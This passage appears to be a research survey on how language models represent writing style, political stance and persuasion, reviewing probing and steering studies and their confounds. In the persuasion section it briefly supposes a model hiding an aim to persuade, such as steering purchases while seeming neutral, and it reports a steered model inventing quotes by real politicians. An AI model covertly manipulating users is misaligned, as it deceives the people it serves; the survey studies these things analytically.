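Work on steering generative models towards a style goes back at least to 2024, when Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues published *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*. A follow-up with human raters, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), describes steering at every layer with the mean difference between texts in a target style, such as joyful ones, and texts in contrasting styles. Any difference in topic between the two sets of texts stays in the vector, so if the joyful texts are mostly about weddings, the vector will partly represent weddings.

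Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, reduced this problem by pairing texts. For each headline a user had written, they had GPT-3.5 write another for the same article without seeing the user's. They ran both headlines through the chat version of Llama 2 7B, took the difference between their last-token activations, and averaged these differences over the user's history to get that user's style vector. They did the same for product reviews, tweets and other kinds of writing.

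Zhang and colleagues also trained a logistic regression for each user to tell the user's texts from the model-written ones. Averaged over users, the AUC was above 0.85 at every layer and rose with depth. They take this as evidence that the whole network encodes the style of individual users.

But a person wrote the texts in one class and a machine wrote those in the other, so a probe that detects machine-written text would succeed for every user without capturing anything particular to any of them. Dugan and colleagues found that such text is not hard to detect, even with simple style statistics. Zhang and colleagues also tried other models in place of GPT-3.5, but this does not help because the comparison texts are still machine-written.

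Some of the paper's other evidence does concern individual users. For one user, the tokens closest to the style vector included a colon, "for", "What" and "Need", which fits a habit of writing headlines like "Parent Alert: Tips for Keeping Your Children Safe this Summer". The users' vectors also form several clusters. If the vectors only detected machine-written text, they would be much the same for every user. Topic may explain part of the clustering, though. The paper attributes one cluster to a fondness for dashes, but all six headlines it prints from that cluster are about American politics.

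Steering with the vectors brought Llama's output closer to what the users had written. A standard measure of word overlap rose from 0.109 to 0.137 for titles of scholarly papers, but only from 0.0398 to 0.0411 for news headlines. The vectors might capture each user's style, but a vector that only made the output sound more human might also increase the overlap. Steering with another user's vector would distinguish between these explanations. So would a probe that tells one user from another, but the paper does not include one.

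*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) compares authors with each other. For each of six aspects of style, including tone and vocabulary, it measures how often a direction ranks the target author's text above another author's. Comparing two authors removes the contrast between human and machine, but topic can again be a confound unless both authors write about the same things.

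An author's style also may not correspond to one direction. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares vectors extracted from an author's texts with vectors that a trained network predicts. The two kinds worked about equally well for steering, yet their average cosine similarity was between −0.03 and −0.05, about the same as for unrelated vectors. By contrast, the sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found by different methods were fairly similar. One vector might make the output match the author's punctuation and the other the author's sentence length, and either could be enough for the style to be judged a match. The paper cautions that a stronger conclusion would require comparing vectors from separate texts by the same author with vectors from different authors.

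### Style embeddings that still contain the topic

Many researchers measure style with a separate model that produces style embeddings. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts by the same author and dissimilar vectors to texts by different authors. Since authors tend to return to the same topics, here too the training can reward the model for recognizing topic.

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, tested two published style models that were meant to limit this. The test sentences, such as "This tempeh is forgettable and lifeless", were about food or drink and, independently, positive or negative. Probes on the style embeddings identified the sentiment every time, and identified whether the item was food or drink 97% of the time for one model and 96% for the other. Because topic and sentiment were independent, the probes cannot have inferred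 the topic from the adjectives.

Wibisono and Wang then trained their own network to split a text's embedding into a content vector and a style vector. The network had to rebuild the original embedding from the two vectors, and give similar content vectors to texts with the same content and similar style vectors to texts in the same style. This worked on the food and drink sentences. A classifier reading the style vector identified the sentiment 100% of the time and the topic 52% of the time, while one reading the content vector identified the topic 100% of the time and the sentiment 53% of the time. These sentences were an easy case because the content was one noun and the style was two adjectives.

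The network did much worse on news headlines. For each of 20,000 headlines, Llama 3.1 8B wrote one version with the same content in another style and one with other content in the same style. The researchers report that what the network learned as "style" was mostly grammatical structure. When they gave "Court rules NY Democrats gerrymandered district boundaries" the style of a headline that began "Togo: How AI Helped Deliver Cash Aid", the result, "NYC: Democratic Policy Delivers to Neighborhoods in New York City", copied the colon but lost the court ruling.

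The instructions to Llama explain much of this failure. They required the same-style versions to keep an identical grammatical skeleton, so the network learned to treat style as grammatical structure. Some of the same-content versions were also inaccurate. In one original headline, Whoopi Goldberg tells "racist fantasy fans" to get a job. Llama's version refers to fans of "racist fantasy", which moves the racism from the fans to the books. The experiment shows that parallel texts are hard to produce automatically, but it is only weak evidence that style and content cannot be separated.

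#### Turning a style vector into a description

Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, translated style embeddings into words to find out what they contain. They compiled 1,010 style instructions, such as "use all caps for emphasis", and had three language models answer questions from online forums while following one to ten of these instructions. This produced 1.8 million texts with known styles. They computed each text's style embedding and trained a small network to convert it into 20 artificial tokens, from which a frozen language model had to reproduce the instructions. One output was "The author uses poetic descriptive style, uses anaphora in sentence beginnings."

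The decoded descriptions matched the true instructions better than descriptions by a language model that read the text. The gap is partly due to format, since even randomly drawn instructions scored higher than the language model's descriptions. The steering results are more convincing. When a model followed the decoded descriptions while answering new questions, the style embeddings of its answers came closer to the target than with any other method, including when a person had written the target text. Two style models not used in training gave consistent results.

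Kim and Jurgens checked a sample of descriptions and found no information about content. This check can't reveal much, because the decoder learned to produce only style instructions, so its output could not have included a topic even if the embedding encoded one. A probe like the one for food and drink would be a better test. In their map of the embeddings, unprompted model answers lay close to "use professional language only", while human answers lay close to "use short, punchy words". Human and machine writing evidently differ in style, which is also relevant to the user vectors.

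### Removing content from emotion vectors

Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, tried to remove content from the vectors rather than from the texts. A model answered each of several hundred everyday scenarios twice, once neutrally and once with a given emotion. The difference between the two answers' average activations is the shift for that scenario. The paper then describes subtracting the average shift for the emotion, removing the main directions along which the remainders vary, and taking the largest direction left as the emotion vector.

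The subtraction in this procedure is puzzling because it removes what the angry answers have in common, which would normally serve as the anger vector. Suppose anger shifts the activations by (3, 1) in a scenario about money and by (3, −1) in one about a neighbour. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are the differences between the scenarios. Sofroniew and colleagues instead subtracted the average over all emotions. This keeps what is specific to each emotion.

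The authors' actual calculation probably differs from the equation. They plot the cleaned shifts and report a separate cluster for each emotion, but if they had subtracted each emotion's own average, all the clusters would have nearly the same centre. The vectors also had the intended effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o's rating of the target emotion rose with the steering strength, while similarity to the unsteered answer fell:

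| Steering strength | Emotion (0–100) | Embedding similarity | GPT-4o's rating of consistency (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

These figures do not establish Yong and colleagues' suggestion that emotional tone and the meaning of the task are roughly orthogonal in the model. At the strongest setting, which has by far the largest effect on emotion, GPT-4o rated the content as noticeably changed. However, the unsteered answers score a perfect 1.000 only because they are compared with themselves. The model sampled its words at random, so two unsteered answers to the same question would also differ, and comparing them would show how much of the decline is due to steering.

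### Where style appears in depth

Researchers have also looked for style in individual neurons. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) examined 32,768 neurons in layers 16 to 23 of a language model and found that 27,122 (83%) distinguished two kinds of prose at the 5% significance level. The neuron that separated them best was in layer 18, and its average activations for the two kinds were 1.4 standard deviations apart. If the activations are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.84. So many neurons respond to the difference that calling one a "style neuron" hardly distinguishes it from the rest, much as Reichman and colleagues found for emotion.

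The evidence on depth comes from rather different contrasts:

| Study | Texts compared | Strongest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A user's texts and GPT-3.5's | Late; steering works best from about layer 15 of 32 |
| *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* | One author's texts and another's | Middle for most aspects; 10 to 20 for tone and perspective |
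| *Atomic Literary Styling* | Two kinds of prose | 18, with neuron counts only for 16 to 23 |
| Yong and colleagues | Posts by users labelled depressed and by others | Final third of 28 |

The last row is the paper's justification for steering emotion at the final layer. But people with depression may also write about different topics, which could produce the same curve.

Together, the studies place style in the middle and later layers, somewhat later than sentiment. Di Palma and colleagues' sentiment probes for film reviews did best in the middle layers when they used the last token, and often in earlier layers when they pooled across tokens. The difference is plausibly real, because one word can reveal a reviewer's opinion, while a preference for short sentences or colons can be detected only after attention heads have combined information from many positions. Style also affects which of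 several near-synonyms comes next, and the late layers finalize the prediction of the next word.

The difference could equally come from the comparisons. Machine-written text is usually more predictable to language models than human text, and predictability should be easiest to read from the layers that form the prediction. That alone might make the AUC in Zhang and colleagues' study rise with depth. Deciding between these explanations requires probing for both sentiment and style on the same texts in the same model.

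Parallel texts would make such a comparison possible, and Liu, Du and colleagues recommend extending their work to generative models. A researcher could run matched passages through an open model, train a style probe at each layer with full overlap, and remove the direction each probe finds. If the retrieval probe still matched the passages as well as before, but a newly trained style probe did no better than chance, then the style could be removed from that layer without losing the content.

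## Political stance in posts, speeches and generated answers

Researchers who study style have to find or write parallel texts, but those who study political stance can use existing labels. Politicians belong to parties and vote in public, and rating companies score news outlets from left to right. Nobody made these labels for language model research, so researchers can't have shaped them to suit a probe. This is probably the main reason politics is the best-studied kind of stance.

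The most common ideology score for US politicians is DW-NOMINATE, which political scientists calculate from voting records. It places members of Congress who usually vote together close to each other. Its main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

### What a party label mixes together

Suppose a member of Congress tweets "The open border is a disaster for our ranchers." A probe could label the tweet Republican based on its topic (the border), its vocabulary ("open border"), its likely speaker (someone from a ranching district) or its position (border controls are too weak). Only the position is a stance as Mohammad and colleagues define it, because it takes a side on a target.

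The policy a text supports and the wording it uses are usually typical of the same party, but not always. "A carbon tax lets the market cut emissions without one new bureaucrat" supports a policy more popular with Democrats in wording more typical of Republicans. A probe trained on party labels could label this sentence Democratic or Republican and still classify most tweets correctly.

### Lawmakers' names and attention heads

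Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used the 552 politicians with scores for the 2019–2021 Congress. They asked a model to generate a statement by each politician, started the answer with "In 2019, [NAME] said that", and recorded the output of every attention head before the model wrote anything more. The probes' input therefore reflects what the model associates with the name, rather than the content of a political text.

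The study tested the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. A linear probe for each attention head was trained to predict DW-NOMINATE scores on half of the politicians and tested on the other half. For the best head in Llama, in layer 15, the predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation of 0.854. The best heads in Mistral (layer 16) and Vicuna (layer 24) reached 0.846 and 0.861. Many heads in layers 10 to 20 reached about 0.8, compared with about 0.15 for the best heads when the scores were shuffled. Small neural networks did no better than linear probes overall.

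These correlations are less impressive than they look, because knowing a politician's party is enough for most of the score. Suppose the parties are equally large and every Republican scores higher than every Democrat, which is nearly true of this Congress. A probe that identifies the party perfectly but orders the members of each party at random then has a rank correlation of 0.75. If r is the rank correlation within each party, the overall correlation is

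0.75 + 0.25r.

A correlation of 0.854 corresponds to an r of about 0.4. So the probes seem to capture some information about who is more conservative than their colleagues, but much less than one would expect from 0.854.

#### Names or ideology

The model may also have memorised facts about each politician. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets, such as "Fox News reported that". Ad Fontes Media had scored these outlets using panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst. Rankings from the best 32 heads combined correlated with those scores at 0.798 in Llama, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. Memorised voting scores can't explain this result, but memorised reputations could still contribute for famous outlets, since the model has presumably read that Fox News is conservative.

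Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, measured how much a politician's name contributes. In one condition, the model only had to reverse the letters of the name. Probes on the best heads still reached 0.771 in Llama 2, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833 for the original prompt. Reversing the letters doesn't require information about the politician's views, so most of the probes' success comes from information that the name evokes in any context.

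The probes do respond to text without names. Kim and colleagues applied the probe for one head to each token of an essay that Mistral wrote on immigration. The probe gave liberal scores where the essay described the benefits of immigration and conservative scores where it described the problems. This head therefore followed the side under discussion, which is not necessarily one that Mistral favours. The evidence is a few essays that the researchers judged by eye.

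#### Steering the heads

The researchers also steered up to 96 attention heads along their probes' weights while the models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues. GPT-4o rated how liberal or conservative each statement sounded, and its ratings on a sample closely matched those of a politically balanced group of ten people. The correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion.

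Steering the early and middle layers changed the political slant of the statements, but steering from the middle layers to the last had almost no effect. A late head can therefore predict ideology well even if steering it does little to change the slant. On gun control and climate change, steering in the liberal direction also made statements much longer.

The direction does not transfer to every political task. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji summarises a follow-up, Zhang (2025), which found that such a direction carried over to detecting bias but not to simulating how people vote.

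### A partisan direction for tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) probed politicians' wording instead of their names. The data were 190,491 tweets posted by members of Congress from September 2016 to February 2023, each labelled with its author's party. Tam ran the tweets through the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a logistic regression on the last token's activation at each of the 32 layers.

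In layers 0 to 4, the AUC ranged from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.70. It rose to 0.89 by layer 13, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and then increased slowly to 0.945. Tam chose layer 18 for the other experiments because the direction was stable by then and a change there could still affect later layers. At layer 18, the AUC along the probe's direction was 0.945, and 0.935 on tweets not used in training.

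The paper doesn't describe splitting the data by author or using a word-count baseline. If tweets by the same senator appear in both the training and the test data, the probe can learn that senator's hashtags and home state. Testing the probe on politicians who aren't in the training data would rule this out. Comparing tweets on the same bill would also help, because the parties tend to tweet about different subjects.

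#### Why the mean difference does worse

At layer 18, the mean difference between Republican and Democratic tweets had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. That may be true, but a single dimension could produce the same gap.

Suppose the two parties' averages differ by 1 on each of two coordinates. Within each party, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 because it also varies with tweet length, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean difference weights both equally, so variation in length obscures the party difference and the AUC is about 0.56. Logistic regression can give the first coordinate almost no weight and reach about 0.92 from the second. The lower AUC therefore shows that the mean difference overlaps with another source of variation, not that party needs more than one direction.

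#### What Llama answers when asked

When Tam asked Llama for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with an AUC, but the probe's scores for the two parties at layer 18 are 1.94 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 83% if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The probe would then be about 19 percentage points more accurate than Llama's answers.

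Tam points out that many tweets, such as Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus", contain no partisan signal. These tweets can't explain the 19-point gap between the probe and the model, because they are equally hard for both. Tam's explanation is that Llama encodes more about party than its answers about party show, and uses it implicitly in its framing, tone and choice of sources. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned from well over 100,000 labelled tweets, while the prompt contained no examples. Di Palma and colleagues' comparison of probes with prompts has the same problem.

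### What changes when a model is steered left or right

Tam tested whether the direction affects Llama's output on 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues. Steering moved the activation at layer 18 by 15% to 30% of its length. Ablation removed the probe's direction at that layer. The paper prints these five examples, shortened here:

| Prompt | Steered left | Steered right | Direction removed |
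|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | cover every American | be a nightmare for taxpayers | be a step back for patient care |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | help about 41 million workers | cost a family $1,200 a year | help low earners but may cost jobs |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be reckless | raise costs for sick people | cause a public health crisis |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a grave threat to democracy | a power grab by Trump, though 13 justices would be constitutional | a disaster for democracy |
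| Bernie Sanders represents | the progressive wing of his party | the radical left | Vermont in the Senate |

Tam describes three kinds of change. The position reversed on Medicare and the minimum wage. The register, or way of arguing, changed on Obamacare, where both versions opposed repeal but one quoted a Democratic politician and the other cited medical charities. The model also invented statements by real people, for example falsely attributing a prediction of a 20% to 30% tax increase to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks.

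The table is weaker evidence of "systematic and predictable" changes than the paper claims. Steering right did not produce a conservative position on Obamacare. On the Supreme Court, the left-steered answer opposes adding justices and the right-steered answer defends the legality of adding them, the reverse of what one would expect. Tam does not report how often each kind of change occurred in the 150 prompts or what effect a random direction of the same strength would have.

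#### Position, register and claimed facts

Steering along the direction changed the position, wording and claimed facts in the model's answers on the minimum wage, which cited different studies with different findings. If the direction represented only stance, steering should have changed which side the model argued for without changing what it presented as fact.

This doesn't prove that the direction itself contains facts, because steering may only have made "nightmare" more likely, after which a hostile quotation from a Republican is a natural continuation. To test this, a researcher could give the unsteered model the words "Medicare for All would be a nightmare for taxpayers, says" and see whom it quotes. If it also invents a statement by a Republican, the fabrication comes from the words rather than from a fact stored along the direction.

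Steering also changed Llama's answers to some questions that don't mention politics. Asked for good places to move to, Llama suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Des Moines when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no clear partisan difference. The direction therefore appears to include cultural associations of the two parties, as one would expect from a party label.

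#### Why ablation did not give neutral text

Removing the direction gave a neutral description of Bernie Sanders, but the model still gave a conservative answer on Medicare and liberal answers on other issues. Tam offers three explanations: the model may have a left-wing lean spread through its weights, partisanship may occupy more than one direction, and later layers may restore what was removed at layer 18. The first can't explain the conservative answer on Medicare.

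Another possibility is that zero is not the neutral value. A logistic regression gives both parties equal probability where w·h + b = 0, so unless b is zero, an activation with no projection onto w is classified as one party's. In the earlier example, b is −1.4, so the neutral point is w·h = 1.4, and setting the projection to zero would move a neutral text towards the negative class. Setting w·h to 1.4 would better test whether one direction controls partisanship.

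### Partisan features and their topics

Tam also trained sparse autoencoders on the tweets' activations. Each had 32,768 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. At layer 18, a probe on these features had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the full activations. By the last layer, the difference had almost disappeared.

Of the ten features with the largest weights at layer 18, Tam could interpret five as partisan content. One activated on tweets attacking the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. The 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Republicans. Another activated on tweets about voting rights and democracy, and its top 30 were all by Democrats.

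Neither feature isolates a position. The Republican feature combines a target, several topics and a hostile tone. Which party it tracks depends on who is in power, since members of Congress rarely attack a president of their own party. This feature closely resembles the one for criticising Congress that Peng and colleagues list. A third feature, which was active on high-conflict rhetoric, comes closer to capturing tone without stance. Of its top 30 tweets, 16 came from one party and 14 from the other.

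### Neurons for politics in general and for single topics

Training a model to give right-leaning answers about race can also move its answers on the economy to the right. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for MLP neurons that might explain this.

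In one study, researchers trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of the same model for each of six topics, ran both on the same text and measured how much each neuron's activation differed between them. They called neurons whose difference exceeded a threshold on all six topics "general political neurons" (about 4.35% of the total), and those that exceeded it on only some topics "topic-specific" (about 0.65%). The paper describes the second group as unique to one topic, but its formula also includes neurons shared by up to five. Most political neurons were in the top layers.

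The researchers then copied these neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original model, which mostly leaned left. Copying the general neurons moved answers to the right on all topics, while copying the topic-specific ones mainly affected their own topic. Freezing the general neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics by 20% on average.

The difference between the two groups is good evidence that some of what a model learns about one issue is shared with others. The location is less certain, because a change in an early layer alters the activations of all later ones, so differences between two trained copies tend to accumulate towards the top. Late neurons can therefore have high scores even if training changed earlier layers most. The experiment also identifies neurons involved in a stance the researchers trained into the model, and these may not be the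 neurons that represent the stance of a tweet the model reads.

### More than one political dimension

A voter can want higher taxes and stricter policing, so one left–right direction may combine positions that should be separate. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, divided politics into four dimensions:

- economic: equality or the market
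- diplomatic: global or national interests
- civil: liberty or authority
- social: progress or tradition

For each of 970 news headlines, GPT-4o wrote statements from both ends of a dimension. This holds the topic fixed, which labeling tweets by party does not, although GPT-4o may have used phrases typical of each side.

In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, four separate linear probes classified new statements with an average accuracy of 92% to 96% at the best layers. A single left–right probe did almost as well on these statements, but its accuracy fell on items from a political quiz and a media-bias test, while the four separate probes stayed accurate. A left–right direction that works on one collection of statements may therefore be a mixture that depends on the issues in that collection, much as the early truth probes depended on whether their training sentences contained negation.

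The paper's clearest example of mixing is in Llama 3 8B, where the vectors for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model mixes left and right concepts in early layers and separates them later. But they computed these vectors with a version of PCA, which can pick up variation that isn't political. In four of the eight models, this method classified statements barely better than guessing. The correlation at layer 8 may reflect a difference in phrasing that both sets of pairs shared.

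Hu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B politically to the right and used the logit lens to find the most likely next word at each layer. When they asked the model about taxing the rich to help the poor, that word was "negative" until the last two layers, where it became "subject", probably the start of a reply that the question is subjective. A model can therefore avoid taking sides in its answer even when its earlier layers favoured one.

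### Adopting a political persona

All these methods assume that a direction means the same thing whichever persona the model adopts. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested this in *Persona Perspectives* by telling Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. For each persona, they recorded activations for 9,493 common words and computed 33 directions from pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and liberal–conservative.

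Without a persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad" (r = 0.02). With a persona, words nearer to that persona's political label were also nearer to "good" (r = 0.75 for the liberal persona and 0.79 for the conservative one). The angles between the directions also changed, in similar ways across eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. These changes resembled the differences between static word vectors trained on liberal media and those trained on conservative media (average correlation 0.64).

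Some of this may reflect the reply the model is about to give. Kozlowski and colleagues asked questions such as what a word brings to mind, and read the model's activations at the last token before the answer. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's activations at that position mostly reflect the tone it is about to use. When Kozlowski and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens of the question, the pattern was almost the same, but the changes were about half as large.

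They also tested whether the new angles matter for behaviour by steering along one direction and measuring the side effects on another. For the conservative persona, the angles computed under that persona predicted the side effects with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the liberal persona's angles. A persona therefore seems to change how concepts influence each other, which adding a fixed "conservative" vector to every activation would not do.

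#### Truth under a persona

The experiment most relevant to separating stance from facts used a truth probe. The researchers trained the probe on statements of uncontroversial facts, such as a film's genre, while the model had no persona, and then froze it. The probe remained accurate on such statements when the model was given either of two personas. They then applied it to 360 statements on 12 disputed subjects, including climate change and election fraud.

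Without a persona, the probe gave a median probability of 86% of being true to claims that liberals tend to endorse. The median rose to 98% with the liberal persona and fell below 50% with the conservative one. The claims and the probe stayed the same, so the persona had changed the activations. For claims that conservatives tend to endorse, the probe gave higher probabilities with the conservative persona than with the liberal one, but it still classified many of them as false.

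In this model, truth and political stance therefore appear fairly separate for ordinary facts, but for disputed claims the probe's output depends on the side the model has adopted. The model may still represent the facts correctly, because the probe may be detecting what the persona would assert. A probe like the one von Klinski and colleagues trained, which stayed accurate during role-play, could test this. If it gave the same result for a disputed claim under both personas, the model would still have a representation of truth independent of the persona's stance.

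### Outside the United States

A single direction looks natural for American politics because most issues there divide the same two parties. Nourji repeated the experiment on politicians' names with 695 members of the European Parliament from 15 countries, who served between 1999 and 2004 and whose scores also came from voting records. The best heads reached correlations of 0.415 in Llama 2, 0.667 in Llama 3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen 2.5, well below the 0.833 to 0.881 for the 2019–2021 Congress. The models have probably read less about most European members, especially in English. The age of the data isn't the main reason for the lower correlations, because members of Congress from the same period gave 0.798 to 0.874.

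Heads that did well for Congress also tended to do well for the European Parliament. The two rankings of heads correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 between either ranking and the one for reversing names. Nourji sees this as evidence of a partly shared structure for ideology. However, the two political prompts have almost the same wording, while the name-reversal prompt is worded differently. The same heads might carry any fact about the named person to the end of a political prompt. Probing for the politicians' ages with the original prompts would show whether the overlap is specific to ideology.

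Steering vectors from English text can also affect answers in other languages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) trained probes on liberal and conservative statements in English, then steered 256 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B while it took the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire. The model's answers shifted in the intended direction in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

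Steering in the liberal direction at medium strength raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 in Turkish, but only from 0 to 1.1 in Slovenian. Some of the shift in Turkish may therefore come from which questions the model still answered. The test's categories are also Western, as Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge.

Disputes between countries do not fit a left–right scale. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that when a dispute involved countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. No prompting technique they tried changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar. They measured answers, not activations, so it remains unknown whether the language of the prompt shifts a model's activations along the same directions as a political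 persona does.

### Heads, neurons or one direction

The studies place political stance in different parts of the model:

| Study | Main input | What they examined | Strongest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Politicians' names | Attention heads | Mostly 10 to 20 of 32 |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Political statements | Attention heads | 30 of 32; also 11, 13 and 26 to 31 |
| Tam | Tweets | Residual stream | From 14 of 32 |
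| Hu and colleagues | Paired statements | Residual stream | From the middle onwards |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers by retrained models | MLP neurons | The top layers |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Words, with a persona | Residual stream | The second half |

None of these studies compared heads with neurons, so each found stance in the kind of component it examined. Their results are compatible, because heads and MLPs both write to the residual stream. In the experiment on politicians' names, attention heads carry information about the name to the last token, where a probe on the residual stream could detect it from that layer on. Neurons in late layers can use that information to select between words such as "reckless" and "overdue". This would explain why steering late heads did little in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, since earlier layers had already supplied most of the information.

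Researchers could check this account on a single model. If u is Tam's direction at layer 18, then apart from rescaling,

u · h(18) = u · h(0) + Σ u · (head outputs) + Σ u · (MLP outputs),

where h(0) is the token's embedding and the sums run over all layers up to 18. Computing each term for the same tweets would show how much of the partisan score comes from each head and each MLP. Patching the largest contributors one at a time, between tweets that take opposite sides on the same bill, would then show which of them affect what the model writes.

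## Persuasion and rhetoric in conversations

A tweet can express its author's stance without trying to persuade anyone. Persuasion also involves a listener and an intent to win them over, but most studies of persuasion inside language models measure something easier to label than that intent.

### Wording, strategy, outcome and aim

Suppose a heat-pump installer tells a homeowner, "The national testing laboratory found that this model halves most heating bills." The homeowner answers, "Thanks, but I'll keep my boiler." The wording is plain, with no loaded words or pressure. The strategy is an appeal to credibility, based on the laboratory's reputation. The aim is presumably to sell a heat pump, and the outcome is failure.

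An annotator can judge the wording from the sentence alone and the strategy with a list of categories. The outcome appears in the listener's reply or later actions. The speaker's aim may not show in the text, so a probe trained on any of the other three labels can be accurate on that label without detecting the aim.

The difference between strategy and aim matters especially for chat models. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found logical appeals in 77.4% of conversations with language models, although nobody had asked the models to persuade. Logical appeals were the most common technique even in answers to questions from "explainlikeimfive", a forum for simple explanations. Explanations also give reasons, so a logical appeal is weak evidence of an aim to persuade. A model could also hide an aim to persuade. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) proposes ten categories of hidden intention for language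 models, which include influencing what people buy while appearing to offer neutral assistance.

### Probes for outcome, strategy and personality

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained separate probes for the outcome of a conversation, the persuader's strategy and the listener's personality. GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 for each class. The researchers ran them through Llama 3.2 3B and trained logistic regressions on the activations at layer 26, near the end of the model. They then tested the probes on two collections:

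| | DailyPersuasion | PersuasionForGood |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | GPT-based agents | Pairs of people |
| Typical length | 10 turns | 20 turns |
| Task | Persuade on everyday topics | Persuade the other person to donate to charity |
| Outcome label | GPT-4's judgement | Whether the person donated |
| Conversations in the outcome test | 186 | 401 |
| Turns where the outcome was most readable | The last one or two | The middle (8, 10 and 12) |

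The researchers applied the outcome probe after each turn to track its AUC through the conversation. On the generated dialogues, the AUC stayed low for most of the conversation and reached 1.0 at the second-to-last turn. On the human dialogues, it peaked at the listener's turns in the middle and was lower near the end.

These peaks mostly reflect when the listeners announced their decisions. In the generated dialogues, a sceptical listener typically gives in at the end. In the human ones, people tend to decide halfway through, then discuss practicalities and say goodbye. When the researchers asked Llama for the outcome directly, its answers were also most accurate at about these turns. The peaks therefore show where the decision occurs in the conversation, but they don't show that Llama represents persuasion in a particular way.

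#### The friendly goodbye

In one human conversation, the listener refused to donate, saying "I just can't see doing that." The probe's estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply at the refusal, but rose again when the two speakers wished each other a good day. Jaipersaud and colleagues conclude that the probe does not distinguish this positive sentiment from persuasion. The training data would make this error more likely if listeners who agree usually sound pleased as well.

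The researchers also deleted single words from the listener's replies. Deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal greatly raised the probe's predicted probability of persuasion, while deleting a positive word such as "Ok" from an acceptance had a weaker effect. The probe therefore seems to detect whether the listener is accepting or refusing, which is a sensible way to predict the outcome but requires no information about why the listener agreed.

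Persuasion succeeded in most of the original conversations in both test collections, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional failures. The human test set therefore includes some machine-written refusals, and differences in style may have made the two outcomes easier or harder to separate. The probe can't have learned these differences in training, because GPT-4o wrote all of its training dialogues.

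#### Strategy labels that annotators dispute

The strategy probe chose between logical, emotional and credibility appeals. Testing it was difficult because GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy the human persuaders were using. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They obtained 0.33. If chance agreement were 40%, for example, this would mean that the two annotators agreed 60% of the time, since (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.33.

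Because the labels were this uncertain, the researchers averaged the probe's probabilities for the three strategies over many conversations and compared the averages with those from a small GPT-4.1 model, rather than calculating an accuracy. For most turns, the probe's averages were closer to GPT-4.1's than the averages from prompting Llama were. Credibility appeals were the most common strategy according to both the probe and GPT-4.1.

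Matching averages are a weak test, however. If GPT-4.1 labels the first of two conversations "credibility" and the second "emotional", and the probe does the opposite, their averages are identical even though they disagree about both conversations. In one example that the researchers examined by hand, the credibility score peaked at three turns where the persuader appealed to credibility, but it was also moderately high during the first half of the conversation, which contained no clear appeal to credibility.

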